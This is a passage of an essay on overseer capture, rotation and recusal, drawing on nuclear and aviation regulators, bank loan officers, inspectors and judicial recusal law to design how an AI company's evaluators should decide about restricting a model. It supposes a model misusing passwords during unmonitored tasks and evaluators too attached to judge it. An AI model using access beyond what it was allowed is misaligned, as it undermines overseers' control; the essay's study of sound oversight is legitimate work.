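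Workload probably contributed. The NRC's task force found that the plant was short of resident inspectors for about a year in the late 1990s, while regional managers were preoccupied with plants they considered more troubled. The agency later expanded its yearly statistics on residents' experience, partly in response to the task force, according to NRC's *Resident Inspector Demographics*.

Something like familiarity did play a part, but across the whole agency. GAO found that the NRC inspected the plant less and asked fewer questions because it regarded the owner, FirstEnergy, as a good performer. A new resident would have inherited that opinion and needed time to connect the rust in the filters with the deposits on the lid. Residents had told GAO that they took a couple of years to see patterns of this kind, so faster rotation might have made the corrosion harder to find.

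A limit on residents' stays also would not have affected the most important decision, which senior officials made at headquarters. In late 2001, NRC staff drafted an order to shut the plant down for an inspection by the end of December, but the agency let it run until mid-February. The NRC's inspector general found that a wish to limit the owner's costs had strongly influenced this decision. The officials had also relied on false information, and FirstEnergy's nuclear subsidiary later agreed to pay $28 million over misleading statements to the NRC.

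### Southwest Airlines and its FAA supervisor

The Southwest case is a clearer example of an overseer too close to the organisation he oversaw. In March 2007 the airline told the FAA that it had missed required inspections for fatigue cracks on 46 Boeing 737s. The planes had made almost 60,000 flights while overdue. The rules required Southwest to ground them until they were inspected, but they made another 1,451 flights over the next nine days. Inspections eventually found cracks in six of the planes.

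The FAA's principal maintenance inspector for Southwest, who supervised other inspectors, knew the planes were still flying. He accepted the airline's report under a programme that shields companies from penalties when they disclose their own violations and fix them promptly. The Southwest manager who dealt with the FAA on compliance had once worked for him as an FAA inspector. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the supervisor had developed an overly collaborative relationship with the airline.

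Two FAA inspectors, Charalambe Boutris and Douglas Peters, reported what had happened and testified to Congress in April 2008. Boutris had been raising concerns since 2003 about how Southwest tracked mandatory safety work. After he complained about the supervisor, an anonymous complaint against Boutris led the FAA to remove him from overseeing Southwest for five months. The supervisor initially kept his role, although he admitted letting the planes fly.

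An organisation that can remove overseers for bias can use that power against those who object. A fixed term reduces this risk because managers can't easily cut it short to silence someone. If an organisation removes people case by case, someone outside their line of management should probably decide, and the organisation should not treat a complaint from the overseen party as sufficient evidence.

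The FAA proposed a fine of $10.2 million in March 2008, and Southwest settled for $7.5 million a year later.

### The argument over rotating FAA supervisors

The Transportation Department's inspector general recommended that the FAA periodically rotate its supervisory inspectors. He also wanted an independent group to investigate inspectors' concerns and a system to alert regional offices and headquarters when inspections fell behind. FAA inspectors had not reviewed Southwest's process for complying with mandatory safety orders since 1999, and 21 key inspections were at least five years overdue. A second office could have found these lapses by checking inspection dates, even if it knew nothing about the supervisor's friendships.

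In July 2008 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have limited principal supervisors to five years with one airline, but it did not become law. The FAA did not adopt general rotation either. It required more senior officials to help handle airlines' voluntary disclosures, and created a way for inspectors to take safety concerns above their local managers. In 2011 it also made former inspectors wait two years before representing an airline they had recently overseen in its dealings with the agency.

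An Independent Review Team of five outside experts, appointed by the Transportation Secretary, advised against compulsory rotation in September 2008. The team thought it would be disruptive and would waste inspectors' detailed knowledge of particular airlines. It preferred that the FAA look for signs of capture in individual offices and deal with them there. Under rotation, an inspector who had learned one airline's fleet, maintenance system and repair contractors would have to start again at another, and might have to move her family across the country.

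That argument is stronger for ordinary inspectors than for supervisors. Boutris's knowledge of Southwest helped him recognise the problem, and a rule that rotated everyone might have moved him before he could pursue it. The supervisor's knowledge of the airline did little good once he stopped enforcing the rules. Rotating only supervisors would cost less and keep experienced inspectors in place, although they would still need a way to bypass a supervisor who was captured in his first year.

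Recusal would have addressed his conflict more directly. The FAA could have barred him from decisions on disclosures handled by a former subordinate, however long he had supervised the airline. It would have needed to know about the relationship, but employment records could have shown that one had worked for the other.

The case also shows that rules written in advance can fail to restrain attached overseers. The rule on overdue planes was clear, but the supervisor let the airline break it. If an AI company required its evaluator to cut off a model's tools after one unauthorised use of a password, someone outside her team would still need to receive the test records automatically and check that she had done it.

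## Loan officers and site inspectors: what a replacement finds

The NRC and the FAA argued about time limits for inspectors without measuring what a replacement would have found. Researchers have come closer to measuring it in banks, restaurants and factories, where the same work often passes from one person to another and each leaves a written judgement.

Suppose the AI company replaces the evaluator who has to judge the four worrying test runs. Her successor might notice faults she had stopped noticing, or be more willing to call a fault serious because he never approved the earlier version. She might also have become stricter in her last months, knowing that he would repeat her tests. Once she has gone, her fondness for the model and her stake in its success no longer affect the decision. The company may be able to get some of these benefits without removing her, so it matters which of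 them produced the improvements that researchers have found.

### Bad loans after the managers leave

A bank that has lent to a failing firm must decide when to admit the money is gone. The manager who approved the loan has a reason to wait, and may lend the firm more in the hope that it recovers. Psychologists call this escalation of commitment, the tendency to put more resources into a failing project because of what one has already invested. *Vicarious Entrapment* gives the example of the Long Island Lighting Company, which set out in 1965 to build a nuclear power plant for an estimated $70 million. It spent over $6 billion on the plant, which never operated commercially.

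*Escalation at the credit window* (Staw, Barsade and Koput, 1997) used nine years of data from 132 California banks to test whether a change of managers weakens commitment to bad loans. When senior executives left, banks tended to set aside more money for expected losses and to write off more bad loans. Higher losses did not predict departures, so the banks were probably not just dismissing executives whose loans had failed.

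That doesn't rule out a common cause. A board worried about its loans might have replaced the executives and ordered a clean-up at the same time. *Effects of CEO Turnover in Banks* avoids most of this problem by studying Indian banks whose chief executives leave at retirement age, however well the bank is doing. The incoming chief executives still set aside more for future losses, and also reduced lending.

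Tantri (2025), in *Role of Bank CEOs In Zombie Lending*, looked more closely at which borrowers lose out. Zombie lending is credit to firms that don't earn enough to repay their debts. Tantri studied some of India's largest corporate loans, which usually need the chief executive's final approval, and compared banks that changed chief executive during a crisis with banks that didn't. He classed a firm as weak if its earnings had not covered its interest payments before the crisis, to avoid counting sound firms that were only temporarily short of cash. New chief executives were less likely than their predecessors to keep lending to firms burdened with debt, according to *Lending in a Crisis*, a summary from ISB, the business school where Tantri works.

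These results fit the idea that people protect their own past decisions. But a newcomer has a bias too. A new chief executive who recognises large losses in his first months can blame them on his predecessor, and his own later results will look better. Share prices fell after the new chief executives in the retirement study made their changes. Investors may have learned of real losses, or thought the newcomers were cutting back too far.

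An AI company would face the same ambiguity if a new evaluator called a model unsafe soon after taking over. He has approved nothing, so he risks little by being harsh. Before concluding that his predecessor was biased, the company should check whether the faults the new evaluator reported went on to cause trouble.

A change of managers doesn't always end a commitment. Long Island Lighting's project ran so long that it probably outlasted many of the people who started it. A successor may also inherit colleagues and customers who want the project to continue.

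### What a new inspector notices

Restaurant inspectors have much less invested in a restaurant than a banker has in a loan, so they offer a better test of whether a newcomer simply sees more. Jin and Lee (2014), in *A Tale of Repetition*, used Florida inspection records from 2003 to 2010 to compare a new inspector's first visit to a restaurant with the previous inspector's second visit. In the version published in 2018, the newcomer reported 13–18% more violations, after adjusting for differences in how strict inspectors were. The gap was larger when the previous inspector had visited more often.

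Jin and Lee attributed their result to inspectors paying more attention on a first visit, and they ruled out capture, such as inspectors becoming friendly with restaurant owners. If they are right, an inspector with no affection for an owner could still be less thorough on later visits.

That makes removal look like a drastic remedy. *Inspection Technology, Detection and Compliance* (Jin and Lee, 2013) examined what happened when Florida gave its inspectors a handheld device that reminded them of 1,000 possible violations. Inspectors then detected 11% more violations. The two percentages come from different comparisons, so we can't subtract one from the other, but the device seems to have produced a similar kind of improvement without reassigning anyone. An evaluator who has run the same tests for eight months might likewise benefit from a checklist that prompts her to look at parts of the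 records she has started to skip.

Jin and Lee also found that restaurants adapt to their inspectors. An owner who knows that an inspector always checks the refrigerator has good reason to keep it cold, but less reason to worry about the storeroom. A new inspector with different habits may look in the storeroom first. Developers could likewise fix the faults an evaluator usually tests for and neglect others. The company could counter this by changing either the evaluator or the tests.

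Factory audits show a similar pattern. Brands hire private auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories around the world. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations at factories they had audited before. They also reported fewer when the supplier paid for the audit, or when the audit team was less experienced, less trained or all male.

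*Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of an earlier version of the study, presents the result on repeat visits as support for rotating auditors. But the result on experience suggests that a replacement should be experienced at the job as well as new to the factory, and an organisation with few experts may not have such a person. If it replaces a veteran with a novice, it could gain a fresh look and still find fewer faults. The summary also reports that auditors with more audit-specific training found more violations, while those with higher educational qualifications did not find significantly more. For an AI company, this suggests that practice in testing models may matter more in a replacement than an advanced degree.

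We can't tell from either study how many violations there really were. A factory that fixed the problems from its last audit should have fewer violations at the next one, whoever does the audit. Auditors might also return more often to factories that are easy to work with, and those may be the better-run ones. A company that wanted firmer evidence about its evaluators could ask a newcomer and a returning evaluator to examine the same version of a model separately, then compare their findings.

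### Loan officers who expect a successor

In these studies, the gains might have come from the newcomer, from the end of an old relationship, or from both. Hertzberg, Liberti and Paravisini (2008), in *Information and Incentives Inside the Firm*, isolated an effect that appears before any newcomer arrives. They studied 100 loan officers who handled small and medium-sized businesses at the Argentine branch of a multinational bank. Each officer recommended how much to lend to a firm and rated its risk every month, so if she lowered a rating, she was reporting bad news about a loan she had helped to make.

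The bank recommended that no officer stay with a firm for more than three years. It did not enforce this strictly, but officers could anticipate the rotation date. In the first two and a half years, the relationship between an officer and a firm had a less than 5% chance of ending in any given month. Among the relationships that reached 34 months, 58% ended within the next three months. The rotation date depended on when the officer had started with the firm, not on how the firm was doing.

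To see whether officers reported honestly, Hertzberg and colleagues checked how well the officers' ratings predicted which firms would default in the following year. Most of these firms also borrowed from other banks, so they could account for those banks' views of the same firm at the same time. At the end of an officer's first year with them, firms rated 2 were 20 percentage points more likely to default than firms rated 1, the safest grade. A year later there was no difference. At the end of the third year, with a handover imminent, the difference was 28 points.

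The ratings had also become too optimistic in the first two years, and in the third year officers corrected this by downgrading firms that were likely to default. According to the version published in 2010, this made the bank's lending decisions more sensitive to officers' reports.

The officers probably knew about many of the problems earlier. Every month they also had to enter each firm's accounts and other checkable facts into a computer program, which produced a separate rating. That rating predicted default no better in the third year than before, so the officers were not collecting more of this information as the handover approached. Hertzberg and colleagues concluded that they had been withholding bad news. The study of audit partners in China could not establish whether the partners had done the same. Even in Argentina, an officer might have thought more carefully about a firm's managers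 shortly before handing the firm over, which the computer rating would not show.

The most useful result for our purposes is that officers whom the bank left in place after the third year had improved their ratings beforehand just as much as those who were replaced. No newcomer had looked at their firms and no relationship had ended, so the expectation of a successor was apparently enough to improve the ratings.

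### Why the officers came clean

Hertzberg and colleagues could not see what the officers earned, so they judged the bank's opinion of each officer by the number and size of the firms she managed. An officer who downgraded a firm in her third year with it went on to manage 15% fewer firms. If she kept quiet and her successor exposed the problem, the damage to her career was two to four times as large. The successor lost nothing by reporting bad news in the first six months, because nobody blamed him for the loan.

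The researchers explain this with a model in which the bank doesn't know how skilled an officer is. A bad loan suggests that she is a poor lender, but noticing that it has gone bad suggests that she is observant. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that half of all officers are skilled. A skilled officer's loans stay sound 70% of the time, and an unskilled officer's 30%. When a loan goes bad, a skilled officer notices 65% of the time and an unskilled one 35%. The successor is equally likely to be skilled or unskilled, so he has a 50% chance of noticing a bad loan.

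The table follows 2,000 loans by each type of officer, assuming that the officers report everything they notice.

| What the bank hears | Skilled officers' loans | Unskilled officers' loans | Chance that the officer is skilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The officer reports a bad loan | 390 | 490 | 44% |
| Only the successor reports a bad loan | 105 | 455 | 19% |
| Neither reports a bad loan | 1,505 | 1,055 | 59% |

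An officer who has noticed a bad loan does better to report it if a successor is coming. If she reports it, the bank's estimate of the chance that she is skilled falls from 50% to 44%. If she hides it, the estimate is equally likely to end up at 19% or 59%, which averages 39%. If no successor were coming, her silence would leave the estimate at about 50%, so she would hide the loan.

The threat doesn't always work. If we change the 70% to 80% and the 65% to 60% (and the figures for unskilled officers to 20% and 40%), a bad loan harms an officer's reputation so much that she is better off hiding it even if a successor is coming. Rotation may therefore do little to make staff honest in an organisation that treats every failed project as proof of incompetence.

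The model also predicts that successors will find little bad news that their predecessors had not already reported. In the bank's records, downgrades were ten times as likely in an officer's third year with a firm as after a handover. Officers reported the bad news because successors were coming, so a manager who judged rotation only by what the successors discovered might have mistakenly abolished it as a waste of effort.

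Officers in the oldest quarter, those over 38, didn't follow the pattern. Hertzberg and colleagues suggest that the bank already had a settled opinion of them, so they had less to lose or gain from any one report. This should concern AI companies, because the people who approve releases tend to be senior and may already have secure reputations. The prospect of a successor might discipline an evaluator in her second job far more than it disciplines her chief executive.

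### Getting the benefit without removing anyone

An AI company could use this effect without rotating its evaluators. A colleague could review an evaluator's files every year and also repeat a random sample of her assessments from the raw test results. She would keep her post but know that somebody might check any decision she made. The evaluator with the four test runs might then hesitate before recording a minor fault.

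For this to work, the colleague needs the records, the skill to find what she missed, and the freedom to report it without harming his own career. The threat must also be real. The bank moved more than half of the Argentine officers who reached three years with their firms, though some stayed on. If an AI company announced random checks and never carried them out, its evaluators would soon notice.

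Rotation also works better if the company can tell who was at fault. Bhowal, Subramanian and Tantri (2020), in *Costs of Job Rotation*, distinguish hard information, which a superior can verify, from soft information, which she can't. Suppose a borrower stops paying six months after a handover. The first officer can claim the loan was healthy when she left, and the second can claim he inherited a bad one. If the bank can't tell who is right, both have less reason to work hard, and rotation can make things worse.

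AI evaluators have some advantage here, since a company can store test records and rerun the same test. But if engineers change the model during the handover, both evaluators can blame the change for any disagreement. The company should keep a copy of the version the first evaluator assessed, so that her successor can repeat her tests on it. An impression that a model has become evasive is softer information, and a company will find it harder to establish who should have noticed.

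There is also some direct evidence that removing staff does harm. Drexler and Schoar, in *Do Relationships Matter*, studied what happened to borrowers when their loan officer went on leave. These borrowers were less likely to get new loans from the bank and more likely to apply elsewhere, miss payments or default. The effects were smaller when the bank expected the officer to go, and Drexler and Schoar link this to whether departing staff have reason to pass on what they know.

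Norden, Van Doornik and Wang (2025), in *Labor Turnover, Information Production, and Bank Risk*, found that high staff turnover makes banks worse at producing information and increases their risk, especially when the banks lose experience and expertise. Planned rotation will still do some harm, but it should do less than this because an evaluator who moves to another model can still answer questions, unlike someone who has left a bank.

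A second check by a colleague can expose an evaluator who hides a fault, but only if the colleague doesn't share her reasons for hiding it. If the whole team owns shares in the company or has grown fond of the same model, the colleague may accept her explanation too readily.

### When two people trade favours

Checks also work less well when overseers have private bargains with those they oversee. Suppose a factory manager agrees to pay an auditor to ignore blocked fire exits. The auditor could take the money and report the exits anyway, or the manager could refuse to pay once the report is filed, and neither could take the other to court. Each keeps the bargain partly because they expect to make another one next year.

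Replacing the auditor removes that expectation, because the manager would have to approach a stranger who might report him. As GAO argued about bank examiners, a short term also makes an overseer less worth winning over. Here the benefit comes from ending the relationship, so it would exist even if the new auditor were no more observant than the old one.

But a known end date can't prevent a single large bribe, or a promise of a job after the auditor leaves. Rotation also works badly if the next auditor comes from the same office and his predecessor can introduce him to the manager.

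The findings from Florida and Argentina don't depend on bargains of this kind. Jin and Lee ruled out capture, and the loan officers were protecting their own reputations. So we can't use these results to judge how well rotation prevents corruption.

Very few evaluators will take a bribe from an AI company, and a model has nothing to pay them with, but an evaluator can still benefit innocently from the model she oversees. She may rely on it to write her test code and summarise her results, so restricting it would slow her work. Assigning her to evaluate another model would end that dependence only if she also stopped using the first one as an assistant. The company could more easily give her a different assistant and leave her assignment unchanged.

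### When an admission leads to removal

The Argentine officers could not postpone a handover by rating a firm well, because the date was fixed. The incentive is different when a bad rating brings in a replacement. McNamara, Moon and Bromiley (2002), in *Banking on commitment*, studied commercial lending decisions and found that closer monitoring and a change of decision-maker both reduced escalation. But these remedies also led some lenders to resist downgrading a risky borrower when the downgrade would have triggered the intervention.

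A loan officer who honestly reported a client's problems would give her superiors a reason to watch her or take away the client. *Credit and Punishment* (2020) found that bankers became more likely to leave their jobs when companies got into trouble with loans they had arranged, especially if the losses were severe. The research did not test whether bankers hid problems, but they would have had another motive to do so.

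As a rough calculation, an employee who cares only about her career will admit a problem when the harm to her career from admitting it is less than the harm from exposure multiplied by the chance of exposure. In Argentina, exposure by a successor hurt an officer's career two to four times as much as reporting the bad news herself. If exposure were twice as harmful, she would speak up only if she thought it more likely than not. If it were four times as harmful, a chance above one in four would be enough.

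Now suppose an AI company announces that it will bar any evaluator who admits to being attached to a model from decisions about that model. An evaluator who admits it would lose the most important part of her job, and she could hide it with little risk of exposure because affection leaves almost no evidence. The policy would therefore take authority away from evaluators conscientious enough to speak up and leave it with those who stay quiet to protect their careers.

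The company may end up with worse evaluators than it had before. Say six of its twenty evaluators are attached to the models they test, and two of them admit it. If the company removes those two, it loses the people who were most honest about their bias and keeps four attached evaluators, who have now seen that admitting attachment gets people removed.

The same danger applies to faults in the model. If the evaluator reports that the four test runs are serious, she also casts doubt on her earlier assessment, and the company might take her off the model as a precaution. Colleagues who expect this will be tempted to describe serious faults as minor, and the company's attempt to make its evaluators more impartial would leave it knowing less about its models.

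Someone who admits to a serious conflict may have to step aside, and the courts have rules for disclosing such conflicts. But the company can make the admission much less harmful to her. It can take her off one decision rather than the whole model and protect her pay and prospects. If she reports a fault in something she approved, it can credit her for finding it and ask a colleague to make the next decision with her.

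An organization could also stop treating recusal as a sign of guilt. It could require every evaluator to hand one important decision a year to a colleague and let them choose which. Someone who felt too close to a model could then step aside without telling anyone why.

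## Recusal of judges and officials

A company that lets evaluators step aside without giving a reason still needs to know when one of them must. American law has rules on when government officials and judges must step aside. These rules are strictest about money and give the least guidance on affection.

### Money, relationships and appearances

Section 208 of the federal criminal code makes it a crime for an executive branch official to take part personally and substantially in a matter in which she knows she has a financial interest. The interests of her spouse, minor children and business partners count as hers, as do those of an employer she is negotiating with for a job. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *5 C.F.R. Part 2640* (2016), the law applies when the matter would have a direct and predictable effect on that interest.

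"Taking part" includes giving advice, making a recommendation and investigating. An official with a disqualifying interest therefore can't hand the decision to a colleague and then advise him on it. If the evaluator with the four worrying test runs worked for the government and owned shares in the developer, she would normally have to stay silent about whether to restrict the model.

The test for relationships in the Office of Government Ethics' *Personal and business relationships* (2025) is whether a reasonable person who knew the facts would question the official's impartiality. The rule covers members of her household, close relatives, business contacts, organisations in which she is active, and anyone she worked for in the past year. She considers the question first, but an official chosen by her agency can overrule her. That official can also let her take part despite the doubts, after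 weighing factors such as how much discretion her role involves and how hard it would be to reassign the work.

One example in the rule resembles AI evaluation. A Defense Department employee leads the office testing a new jet engine, and the employee's lifelong best friend runs the manufacturer's aviation division. Friendship isn't among the listed relationships, but a catch-all clause covers other circumstances that might raise doubts about impartiality. Under that clause, the employee could justifiably stop working on the engine.

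The friend in this example is a person, though, and the rule has no example of a tester who has grown fond of the engine. An evaluator's affection for a model would have to come under the catch-all clause, which depends on her raising it. A note to a neighbouring rule from the Office of Government Ethics also allows her supervisor to withhold work because of concerns about impartiality that the rules don't cover.

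Section 455 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code requires a federal judge to step aside from any case in which "his impartiality might reasonably be questioned". The law also lists specific conflicts, including owning any stake in one of the parties, however small, and having worked on the case as a lawyer.

| Conflict | Who decides first | Who can overrule | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official's financial interest | The official | The person who appointed her can grant a waiver | Written waiver in advance if the interest is too small to matter; general exemptions for remote interests |
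| An official's relationship | The official | Her agency's designated official | Permission if the government's need for her outweighs the doubts |
| A judge's apparent bias | The judge | A higher court | The parties may consent after full disclosure |
| A judge's listed conflict | The judge | A higher court | The parties can't consent, but a judge who discovers a shareholding late in a case can usually sell it and continue |

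The rules on financial conflicts are looser for members of government advisory committees. They may serve despite a conflict if the person who appointed them certifies that the need for their services outweighs the conflict. The public can ask to see these certificates and other individual waivers.

Before 1974, the law let each judge decide whether his relationships made it improper for him to hear a case. Congress then added a test of how the situation would reasonably look to others. In a 1988 case, a judge had been a trustee of a university with a financial interest in the lawsuit before him. The Supreme Court sided with the party that wanted him disqualified, even though he had been unaware of the interest. An AI company could likewise act on an evaluator's conflict without first establishing that she knew about it.

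### Opinions a judge forms in court

These rules leave open whether an overseer is biased if she formed a strong opinion by doing her job properly. The U.S. Supreme Court addressed that question for judges in *Liteky v. United States* (1994). In 1983 a federal judge had convicted a Catholic priest named Bourgeois of minor offences committed during a protest at the Fort Benning military base. In 1991 Bourgeois and others came before the same judge, accused of vandalising the base and spilling human blood there.

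The defendants asked the judge to step aside, saying he had shown impatience and hostility in the first trial. He had told Bourgeois that the trial was not a political forum, limited questioning of witnesses by Bourgeois's lawyer, and interrupted a co-defendant's closing argument. The judge refused, and an appeals court agreed, holding that nothing arising from court proceedings could justify recusal.

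All nine justices of the Supreme Court agreed that the judge could stay, but they split five to four over the reasons. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for the majority, rejected the appeals court's absolute rule. He argued that a favourable or unfavourable opinion of somebody counts as bias only if it is in some way wrongful, because it is undeserved, rests on information its holder should not have, or is so strong that its holder would ignore the evidence.

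A judge who has heard all the evidence may think very badly of a defendant without being biased. Scalia quoted an earlier judge's remark that "Impartiality is not gullibility." Judges also routinely rehear cases that a higher court has sent back and try the same defendant more than once.

Under *Liteky*, an opinion a judge forms from evidence in court is not grounds for recusal unless it shows "deep-seated favoritism or antagonism that would make fair judgment impossible". Scalia imagined a judge who first hears of an obscure religious sect during a long trial and comes to hate all its members. That judge would have to step aside, even though he learned everything he knew about the sect in court. But an opinion formed outside court, such as a view of the law acquired by reading scholarship, may be harmless. Scalia therefore treated the source of an opinion as an important factor rather than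 a rule.

The majority also held that a judge's rulings almost never prove bias by themselves. A losing party can appeal, and recusal was never meant to let it remove a judge for ruling against it. Evaluators need the same protection, so a company should not treat a series of harsh findings as proof of hostility to a model.

Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the other four justices, thought the majority's standard too lenient because it would let a judge stay when a fair hearing was unlikely but still possible. Kennedy would have disqualified a judge whenever a detached observer would consider a fair hearing unlikely. He cited an Oregon judge who announced that he would retry a case himself and make sure the woman won again. The majority would presumably have removed that judge too, so the disagreement is about judges who hide their leanings better or hold them less firmly.

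Kennedy's test seems more suitable for an AI company. Courts have good reasons to make it hard to remove a judge, since parties would abuse an easier test and an appeal can correct many mistakes. An evaluator's decision may have no appeal, and reassigning it usually wastes less work than restarting a trial. But Kennedy also wanted a high threshold, and would not have removed a judge merely for having heard an earlier case. Long experience with a model would not be enough to recuse an evaluator under either test.

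### Two evaluators who trust the same model

Suppose two evaluators have spent eight months with a model and both now trust it. One has run 5,000 tests, many designed to get it to misuse passwords, and it has failed very few. The other has had long conversations with it, some about its reasoning and some about her own life.

By the standard in *Liteky*, the first evaluator's trust is no reason to recuse her. The company hired her to form an opinion from tests, and she did. Her trust would become a bias if new results could no longer change it. When the four runs come in, she might see that the model is failing more often than it used to and cut off its tools, or she might assume without reading the records that there is an innocent explanation. The company could ask her beforehand how many failures would change her mind. If she can't name a number, someone else should decide.

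Whether the second evaluator should be recused depends partly on why she was talking to the model. Conversation can be a legitimate test, because a model may contradict itself or give evasive answers under questioning. If she was carrying out an assignment, she formed her opinion on the job, as a judge does in court. If she talked to the model in the evenings because she enjoyed its company, she formed her opinion outside the job, which is a reason for recusal.

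The company also needs to consider what she could have learned from talking to the model. A hundred pleasant conversations are good evidence that it is pleasant to talk to, but weak evidence of what it will do with a password during a long, unmonitored task. If she trusts it with passwords because of those conversations, she has too little evidence for her opinion, which makes it undeserved in Scalia's terms even if the model later turns out to be safe.

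In court, both sides usually hear what the judge hears and can dispute it. Kennedy thought that public proceedings encourage judges to consider carefully whether they should sit. Nobody else hears an evaluator's private conversations, but if the company has logs, a colleague can read them and judge whether they support her view. Without logs, nobody can check her impression, which is a good reason to let somebody else decide about the four runs.

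*Liteky* is less helpful about professional investment. Kennedy acknowledged the argument that a judge who faces the same question twice will want to vindicate his first answer, but accepted that conscientious judges can recognise and correct this bias. The loan officers in Argentina and the bankers in California and India give reason to doubt that most people can do this. An evaluator who signed an earlier assessment should probably not be the only person to decide whether it was wrong.

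### Why a judge's own word is not enough

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Caperton v. A. T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) concerned a judge, Brent Benjamin, who looked for bias in himself and found none. In 2002 a West Virginia jury ordered the Massey coal company to pay $50 million to a businessman, Hugh Caperton, and his companies. Before Massey appealed, the state held an election for its highest court. Massey's chairman, Don Blankenship, spent about $3 million to help Benjamin, then a lawyer, win a seat, more than all of Benjamin's other supporters combined.

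Benjamin won the election and refused three times to step aside from Massey's appeal. He twice joined a three-to-two majority that overturned the verdict. Two colleagues stepped aside before the second decision. One had been photographed on holiday with Blankenship on the French Riviera, and the other had publicly criticised Blankenship. Benjamin, who had become acting chief justice, chose their replacements. A company should avoid this last arrangement in particular, since a person whose impartiality is in dispute should not choose the replacements for others who step aside.

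The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the Constitution required Benjamin to step aside. It did not find that he was biased, and it accepted that he had examined his motives sincerely. But a judge can misread his own motives, and nobody else can check his conclusions about them. The Court therefore asked whether the circumstances would tempt an average judge so strongly that the risk of bias was too high. It compared Blankenship's spending with everyone else's, and noted that when he spent the money, it was already foreseeable that the new judge would hear Massey's appeal.

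This is also the main argument against relying on evaluators to report their own attachment. Like the advisers in the experiment by Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, an evaluator may be biased without knowing it, and one who does know may keep quiet to protect her job. The Office of Government Ethics treats an official's reputation for honesty as irrelevant to whether she should step aside, so asking her to do so doesn't call her honesty into question.

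Disclosure helps less than it might appear to. Suppose the evaluator tells her colleagues that she is fond of the model and then describes the four runs as a minor fault. They know she may be biased, but not by how much, so they can't tell how far to correct her assessment. Some may ignore her altogether, while others may trust her more because she was frank. When a judge discloses a possible bias, the parties can at least insist on another judge. An evaluator's colleagues need a similar power, because otherwise the decision stays with her even after she discloses her attachment.

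Following *Caperton*, a company could look for circumstances that would tempt an average evaluator, such as owning shares, having signed an earlier approval, or having a bonus that depends on a release. The Court relied partly on a 1927 case about a village mayor who tried people for possessing alcohol and received extra pay only when he convicted them. An evaluator who is paid more when a model is released on time has a similar incentive to approve it. The Court was also troubled that Blankenship had, in effect, chosen the judge for his own case. A team that builds a model should therefore have no say in which evaluator assesses it.

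The Court also relied on a 1955 case that is relevant to past approvals. A judge had questioned two witnesses in secret, charged one with perjury and the other with contempt, and then tried and convicted both. The Supreme Court overturned the convictions because the judge could hardly free himself from what had happened in the secret session. Like a judge who rehears a case, he had something to defend, but he had also brought the charges. An evaluator who proposes a restriction and then rules on it would be in the same position, so the rule should apply to harsh evaluators as well as lenient ones.

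Chief Justice John Roberts, dissenting in *Caperton*, complained that the majority gave judges too little guidance on when a probability of bias is too high. Justice Scalia, in a separate dissent, expected parties to use claims of judicial bias as a tactic. The majority replied that the facts were extreme and that similar cases would be rare. A private company can avoid much of this vagueness by writing a list of disqualifying circumstances before any dispute begins.

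Affection is harder to put on such a list. The Court noted that the Constitution had traditionally not required recusal for personal bias alone, and that statutes and codes of conduct dealt with it instead. A company could use the number of months an evaluator has spent with a model as a rough indicator of attachment. But if it took every evaluator off decisions about a model after twelve months, it would in effect be rotating them, and would lose the same expertise.

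### When everyone has the same conflict

Sometimes everyone who could decide a case has a conflict of interest. In 1978, thirteen federal judges sued over laws that had blocked automatic pay increases for judges and other senior officials. They later challenged similar laws, covering four years in all. Every federal judge, including the Supreme Court justices, had an interest in the result.

The Court heard the dispute anyway, as *United States v. Will*, under the rule of necessity, which says that a judge with a conflict should avoid taking part if possible but must decide the case if nobody else can. Bayer (2007), in *The Rule of Necessity*, quotes an appeals court's shorter version: "where all are disqualified, none are disqualified." The justices ruled for the judges on two of the four years and against them on the other two. They were evidently willing to rule against their own interests,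 though we can't know what a court with nothing at stake would have decided.

In *Will*, the Court relied on the rule of necessity only because no other federal judge could take the case without having the same interest. An AI company might try to use the same argument if all its qualified evaluators owned its shares, but it can often ask an outside organisation to decide, or pay some of its evaluators in cash instead of shares. The company may also have caused the shortage of evaluators itself, for example by letting only one person learn how a model behaves. If it relies on necessity more than once for the same reason, it should be training or hiring somebody else.

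The Office of Government Ethics describes a more limited exception for scarce experts. In one example, a tax official is close to finishing a long and complicated audit of a company when her child accepts a junior management job there. Her agency might let her finish, because she is the only person who knows the case well and others will review her work. In another example, a new SEC employee has just left a brokerage that the agency is investigating for insider trading. The agency might keep him off the investigation but let him review one of the firm's routine filings.

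An AI company could divide its evaluator's work in the same way. She might finish a nearly complete series of tests if a colleague checked the results, while someone else decided how serious the four runs were.

### If seven reviewers out of ten trust the system

A company that recuses people for trusting a system can weaken its evidence about the system's safety. Suppose ten reviewers test a safe system, and seven come to trust it while three remain doubtful. If the company regards trust as a sign of attachment and recuses the seven, the other three may vote unanimously to restrict the system. Their vote is very weak evidence about the system's safety, because the company selected them for their doubts.

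Invented figures can illustrate how much information the company loses. Suppose each reviewer, working independently, has a 70% chance of coming to trust a safe system and a 20% chance of coming to trust an unsafe one. Exactly seven trusting reviewers out of ten would then be about 340 times as likely with a safe system as with an unsafe one. But if the company removes everyone who trusts the system, only doubters can remain. At least one will remain 97% of the time if the system is safe and almost always if it is unsafe, so the panel's verdict is nearly the same either way.

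The example assumes that reviewers are more likely to trust a safe system. If the system is so charming that 70% of reviewers trust it whether or not it is safe, seven trusting reviewers are no evidence of safety. Real reviewers also share tests and talk to each other, so their opinions are less independent than the calculation assumes, and 340 would be much too high. A company that doesn't know why its reviewers trust a system can't tell whether recusing them discards good evidence or a shared mistake.

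The company should therefore ask how each reviewer reached her opinion, including those who doubt the system. Perhaps five of the seven who trust it relied on test results and the other two on evening conversations with it. One of the three doubters may have publicly predicted that the system would fail, and may not want to be proved wrong. The company would then have grounds to recuse three people, two who trust the system and one who doesn't, and would keep seven with mixed views. The standard in *Liteky* also covers both favouritism and antagonism.

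Even if the company recuses all seven reviewers, they can still give evidence and answer questions from the people who decide. Section 455 similarly bars judges from deciding a case if they have been a material witness in the dispute or personally know facts that the parties disagree about. A judge's knowledge may still be valuable to the court, but it should come from a witness whom both sides can question.

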